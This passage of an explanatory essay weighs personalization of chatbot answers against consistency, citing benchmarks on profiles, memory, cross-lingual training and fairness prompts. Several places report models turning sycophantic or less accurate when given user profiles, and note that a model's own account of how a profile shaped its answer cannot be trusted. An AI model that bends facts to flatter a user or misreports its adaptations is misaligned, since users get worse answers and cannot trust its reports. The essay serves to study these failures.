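Personal information can also make factual answers less accurate, though the measured effect varies widely. In the PRISK study, adding a profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by up to 4.3%. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, counted how often models lost a right answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt included a relevant preference, such as one for concise explanations. GPT-4.1 lost 5% of its right answers and Mistral-7B lost 26%. In some of these cases the model named none of the options rather than a wrong one, which happened more often when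 it was trying to follow a preference.

Memory can make a model more likely to use personal information when it shouldn't. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models use memories in irrelevant, repetitive or sycophantic ways. Models with memory systems scored 26% to 61% lower than the same models without memory. The more elaborate systems, which summarize information about a user or link events together, tended to do worse than simple ones that only look up old conversations. A company that improves its chatbot's memory therefore has to test again for unwarranted changes in its answers, even if the model itself is the same.

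### What training for sameness can take away

Most measurements of the opposite cost come from research on languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a British user who asks a model about literature. The model names Shakespeare if the question is in English and Cervantes if it is in Spanish. The researchers trained models to stop doing this, and scored consistency separately from how well the answers fitted the user's stated country. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is perfectly consistent, but its answers don't fit the user's country.

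They asked the model everyday questions in eight languages without naming a country. For each question, they took the answer the model gave in the most languages, as long as it gave that answer in at least two and no other answer tied. They then trained the model to prefer that answer in all eight languages. Nobody had to supply a right answer, and many of the questions had no right answer unless a country was specified.

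The table shows the results after the models were then told the user's nationality. Agreement across languages is a kappa score, which corrects for chance, and fit is the percentage of answers that matched the stated country.

| Model | Agreement across languages | Fit to the user's country |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.32 → 0.41 | 42.4% → 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.47 | 49.9% → 43.1% |
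| Gemma-2-27B | 0.62 → 0.66 | 58.4% → 55.9% |

All three models became more consistent. Qwen lost nothing in fit and Gemma lost a little, but Llama lost nearly 7 points. Llama also scored 7.8 points lower on a test of cultural knowledge about the countries in the training data. The same training can do little harm to one model and much more to another, and measuring consistency alone would have missed the difference.

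The training pairs may explain part of the loss. If a question about what people eat for breakfast names no country, no single answer is right everywhere, and training the model to give one anyway teaches it to ignore cues it may need later. Resck and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to its stronger tendency to personalize by language and its narrower language coverage. They recommend such training only where an explicit persona establishes which culture the answer should reflect. A variant of the training that gave less weight to a single winning answer recovered most of Llama's losses.

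*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) found a similar trade-off with four other methods for making a model's knowledge the same in every language. In tests of Gemma 12B in six languages, all four methods raised average accuracy on universal facts, such as how much of the body is water, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on questions with local answers by as much as 3.4 points. Adjusting the model's middle layers for shared knowledge and its deeper layers for local knowledge instead reduced the trade-off but didn't eliminate it.

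The local questions didn't name a country, so the model had to guess it from the language. Someone who asks "What is the emergency number?" in Greek is probably in Greece, where the answer is 112, but a Greek speaker in Melbourne needs 000. The training therefore removed some guesses that are usually right but occasionally dangerous. A model that named the country in its answer would serve both people, but it can't get credit for that on a multiple-choice test.

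Instructions can have the same effect as training. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers wrote 16,000 questions about social groups, which should be treated differently in half the questions and the same in the other half. For example, an American shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Telling models to be unbiased made them miss real differences in nearly every test. Models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now wrongly said that neither sex was.

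Ordinary fairness tests would not have caught this. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 95% on such tests but seldom more than 75% on the new questions. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier tests and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. These models date from 2024, but newer ones show the same pattern with preferences. When Lu, Wu and Zhang added a stricter instruction about when to use a preference, Claude Opus 5 wrongly chose one in 3.6% of cases instead of 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also became less likely to choose a preference when they should have.

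### The case for adapting

People who value personalization can object that the standard answer isn't neutral. Giving everyone at the station the same directions means giving everyone the directions that suit people who can climb stairs. Telling a blind person to restart a router by pressing the button beside the green light is accurate but of little help. If consistency training uses answers to anonymous users as its targets, it will favour whoever those answers already suit.

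Giving everyone the same answer can also hurt experts. As described earlier, some models answered biomedical questions more accurately when the asker seemed to work in the field. Training those models to answer everyone as they answer anonymous users would make them less accurate for the people best able to use the information.

The objection is strongest for questions of value, which may have no correct answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions that depend on a stated value, and advise users to choose the value tests that suit their purpose. A company that trains its model to give everyone one view on euthanasia spreads that view to all its users without correcting an error. Resck and colleagues warn that someone could use consistency training to impose one culture's answers on everyone.

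People can welcome changes that researchers score as harmful in a test. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that adapting to a user's emotional state would be out of place in a factual answer but may comfort someone who uses a chatbot for company. Their human raters' judgments of usefulness also didn't closely follow the measured changes in behaviour. A company therefore can't set the right amount of personalization from a risk score alone.

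A conditional answer can meet many of these objections while still telling everyone the same thing. The chatbot can tell everyone to take the footbridge, or the lift beside the ticket office if they can't use stairs. This also helps a parent with a pushchair who hasn't mentioned it. But an answer that covered ten possible circumstances would be too long for anyone hurrying to catch a train. Personalization is valuable partly because it lets the model leave out what doesn't apply to the user.

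### Keeping both

One remedy is to have the model answer the question before it sees the user's preference. Okite and colleagues built a system that does this, then lightly edits the answer to suit the preference. With Llama-3 70B, the share of right answers that became wrong when a preference was added fell from 5.6% to 1.1%. The share of answers that were either wrong or failed to follow the preference fell less, from 9.0% to 6.5%, so most of the remaining failures were answers that didn't follow the preference.

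This remedy would fail the man in the wheelchair if the first step left out his wheelchair, because a light edit can't turn directions to a footbridge into directions to a lift. The system should therefore give the first step the details an expert would need to answer, such as a wheelchair or a child's weight, and hold back the rest until the editing step. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) proposes a separate step for choosing which facts about the user to leave unused. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) asks the model to choose whether to ignore a preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer. The middle option suits questions where a preference should affect the examples but not the conclusion.

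Asking the model to reflect before it answers is simpler, but it mainly removes visible personal details. Wang, Wu and colleagues had models consider whether the profile and memories were necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding needless personal details rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 when it had no personal information. The model can easily delete a remark about someone's job, but the profile may already have influenced which answer it chose.

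Sun and colleagues intervened in the model's internal activity instead. They trained a detector on cases in which a profile had made a right answer wrong and cases in which it had made a right answer possible. When the detected risk was high, the system removed the profile's effect. Otherwise, it made a small adjustment that could strengthen or weaken that effect. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 75.2% on factual questions and 46.4% on personal ones. The personal score was close to the original 47.2%, but the factual score was 5.6 points lower than with the version that only removed profiles. The method needs access to a model's internals, and the researchers tried it on only a few models, all with publicly available weights.

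The detector's training suggests how to improve consistency training. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 training pairs by adding random personal details to questions, and 5% of the details matter. Then 500 pairs train the model to ignore something it needs to know. The developer can avoid this by sorting the pairs first. If the detail is irrelevant, the training target is the original answer, provided that answer is right. If the detail matters, the target is a verified answer that takes it into account. Training only on irrelevant details is safer than training on an unsorted mixture, but it may still teach the model that personal details never matter, so it makes sense to include both kinds.

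Companies can also tell users when personal information has changed an answer, and let them see the answer without it. Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend clear disclosure, a way to opt out and the ability to delete memories, though they didn't test whether these help. If the man on the all-meat diet could see what the chatbot tells a stranger about cholesterol, he could compare that with his own answer without having to talk to his sister.

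The software can generate a second answer without the profile and compare the assertions in the two answers. It shouldn't rely on the model to report its own adaptations. In the PRISK study, a profile lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy from 99.5 to 64.6, but an automatic judge could trace only about 2% of its answers to the profile. Generating a second answer roughly doubles the computation required, so a company might do it only for subjects such as health, money and law. The software should also show a notice when the assertions conflict, because many people in the experiments described earlier never looked for a second source.

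### Where the trade-off remains

Better training pairs can't remove the trade-off when even an expert would be unsure whether a detail matters. For example, a woman whose profile says she runs marathons might ask about a slow pulse. Her running may explain it, or it may lead the model to dismiss a heart problem. A model that uses such details more readily will give more people an explanation that fits them, but it will also mislead more people whose details are irrelevant. Asking her a question, such as whether she has felt faint, can reduce both errors but takes more of her time. The developer has to decide which error is worse, and the answer can differ between a medical chatbot and one that recommends films.

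Much of the loss measured so far is easier to avoid. The cross-lingual studies trained or tested models on questions that left out the country, and the fairness prompts told models to disregard groups without saying when groups matter. In both cases the model had to treat relevant and irrelevant differences alike. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a system can keep most of its personalization if it learns from examples of both kinds of difference.

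Training a model to resist users' opinions may also make it ignore details that should change its advice. The tests of consistency training described in the previous section covered accuracy, refusals and jailbreaks, and a model could pass all of them and still have this problem. A model that has learned to disregard "I'm fairly sure it was London" might also disregard "I'm pregnant" when someone asks which painkiller to take. A developer could check for this by asking the model a hundred questions that include relevant details, before and after the training, which would take an expert a few days.
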